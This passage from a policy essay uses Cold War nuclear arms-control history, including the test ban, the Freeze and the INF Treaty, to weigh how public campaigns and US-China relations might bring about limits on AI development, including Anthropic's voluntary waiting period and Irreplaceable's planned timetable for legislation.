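Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, since private companies built the plants and governments licensed them. Giugni found only weak signs that protest against American nuclear power succeeded. Licensing gave opponents many chances to delay a plant, but AI companies need no such licence to train a model. Courts may be another route, which is one reason the November lawsuit matters, but the Cold War offers almost no guidance on litigation.

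### Washington, Beijing and the companies

Khrushchev accepted the test ban while he was quarrelling with China, and Gorbachev accepted the zero option on intermediate-range missiles when he wanted to be rid of the Pershing II and the arms race. Protest did not create the Soviet interest in a deal in either case. American and Chinese leaders do not yet seem to have a comparable interest in limiting AI. Bessent believes that China is "probably many years behind" in making chips and wants to keep it behind.

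Being behind in AI could make China more or less willing to accept limits. The Soviet Union signed the test ban while it was behind, but in the early 1950s it had strong reason to catch up before agreeing to any. A shared fear of third parties may be most likely to bring the American and Chinese governments together. The Free Beacon reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, wants the United States to negotiate joint safety principles with China, partly because smaller laboratories could build hacking systems from open-weight models. In 1963 both superpowers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which helped bring them to negotiate, though it was not enough on its own.

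The new channel for AI incidents also has a precedent in the hotline that the superpowers agreed to set up in June 1963, weeks before they signed the test ban. The hotline shows that rivals can begin with arrangements that require no concessions, though it did not cause the treaty.

AI companies are rivals too, and Anthropic's policy shows how far one of them will go alone. Amodei thinks Congress should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The gap roughly reflects how much the company thinks it would lose to its competitors by waiting longer. It also supports the Freeze's basic idea, that people who would refuse to stop alone may agree to stop together.

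### How long it took last time

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo test, March 1954 | Halt to testing, October 1958 | 4 years 8 months |
| Bravo test, March 1954 | Test ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Forsberg's Call, April 1980 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 7 years 8 months |
| Irreplaceable's launch, August 2026 | Binding rules, as planned, January 2030 | 3 years 5 months |

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* has the group building support in 2026, gathering a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028 and winning legislation from a new president and Congress in 2029. That would be quick by Cold War standards, but it is conceivable, because a national law doesn't need another country's agreement. The US government also suspended work on the Sentinel missile system within weeks of an angry public meeting.

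Opponents of the Euromissiles had four years to organise before the first ones arrived, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside evaluators at METR, an AI safety organisation, reported in November that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, and Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. If he is right, rules that arrive in 2030 may come too late to affect the development that campaigners fear most, though that timetable looks sensible if progress slows.

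### What the three positions would advise

Wittner would tell campaigners to get as many people as possible onto the streets and keep them there. He would expect companies and governments to show the most restraint when protests are largest. So far they have shown restraint while protests are still tiny, so the early evidence does not support his view. He could fairly reply that officials fear what a movement may become, and that the midterm results have given them reason to.

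A realist would expect limits only where both governments think a limit makes them safer, and would expect protest to affect mainly how leaders talk. The peace-through-strength version of this view fits Bessent's policy of keeping the lead and negotiating from it. A realist who favors the decline version would look at money instead. Anthropic's market value fell from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion within two weeks of its stock market debut, and if investors lose patience, AI development could slow without any campaign. Campaigners would then probably get credit for a slowdown they did not cause.

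Realists would also advise caution about proposals that serve one side, as the American START proposals did. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on exports of AI technology, and Chinese officials could easily see safety rules that come with such controls as another way to hold China back.

People who think protest works only under certain conditions would advise campaigns to make a limited demand and time it carefully. They would expect a law on AI testing and outside evaluators to do better than a freeze, and a new Congress in January to offer an opening. They might also point to the 1992 halt to American nuclear tests, which President Bush accepted because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. Congress is now considering adding the chip controls to a defence bill that it must pass by the end of the year.

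Several of these lessons rest on very little.

| Inference for AI campaigns | Cold War evidence |
|---|---|
| Mutual demands win more support than one-sided ones | Several cases: the Freeze and the test ban did better than CND's demand, which failed twice |
| Governments ban what they can check and leave out the rest | One case: the test ban |
| Leaders find it hard to withdraw a popular offer | One case: the zero option |
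| Opponents in the president's own party can stop a project | One case: the MX shelters |
| A bill the president needs can carry a limit he dislikes | One case: the 1992 halt to testing |
| Campaigns shrink after a partial win | One clear case, the test ban; the Freeze also faded after Reagan softened his language, but for several reasons |

Under all three positions, a symbolic concession could end the pressure. The White House accord binds nobody. Leaders can affirm the Shenzhen understanding without giving anything up, as they could with the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Supporters can also mistake a small step for a large one. On the day of Sanders's speech, Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models", although the company had only delayed its next model and paused general releases.

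Campaigners cannot easily refuse such concessions without looking unreasonable to the public they need, but they can ask for concessions that are hard to undo. The voluntary halt to nuclear tests lasted less than three years, while the 1963 treaty has kept American, Soviet and British tests out of the atmosphere since. They can also ask for an institution that keeps working after the protests end, as the American arms control agency did after 1963. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let in may be a beginning, but the company agreed to them voluntarily and can ask them to leave until a law requires their presence.
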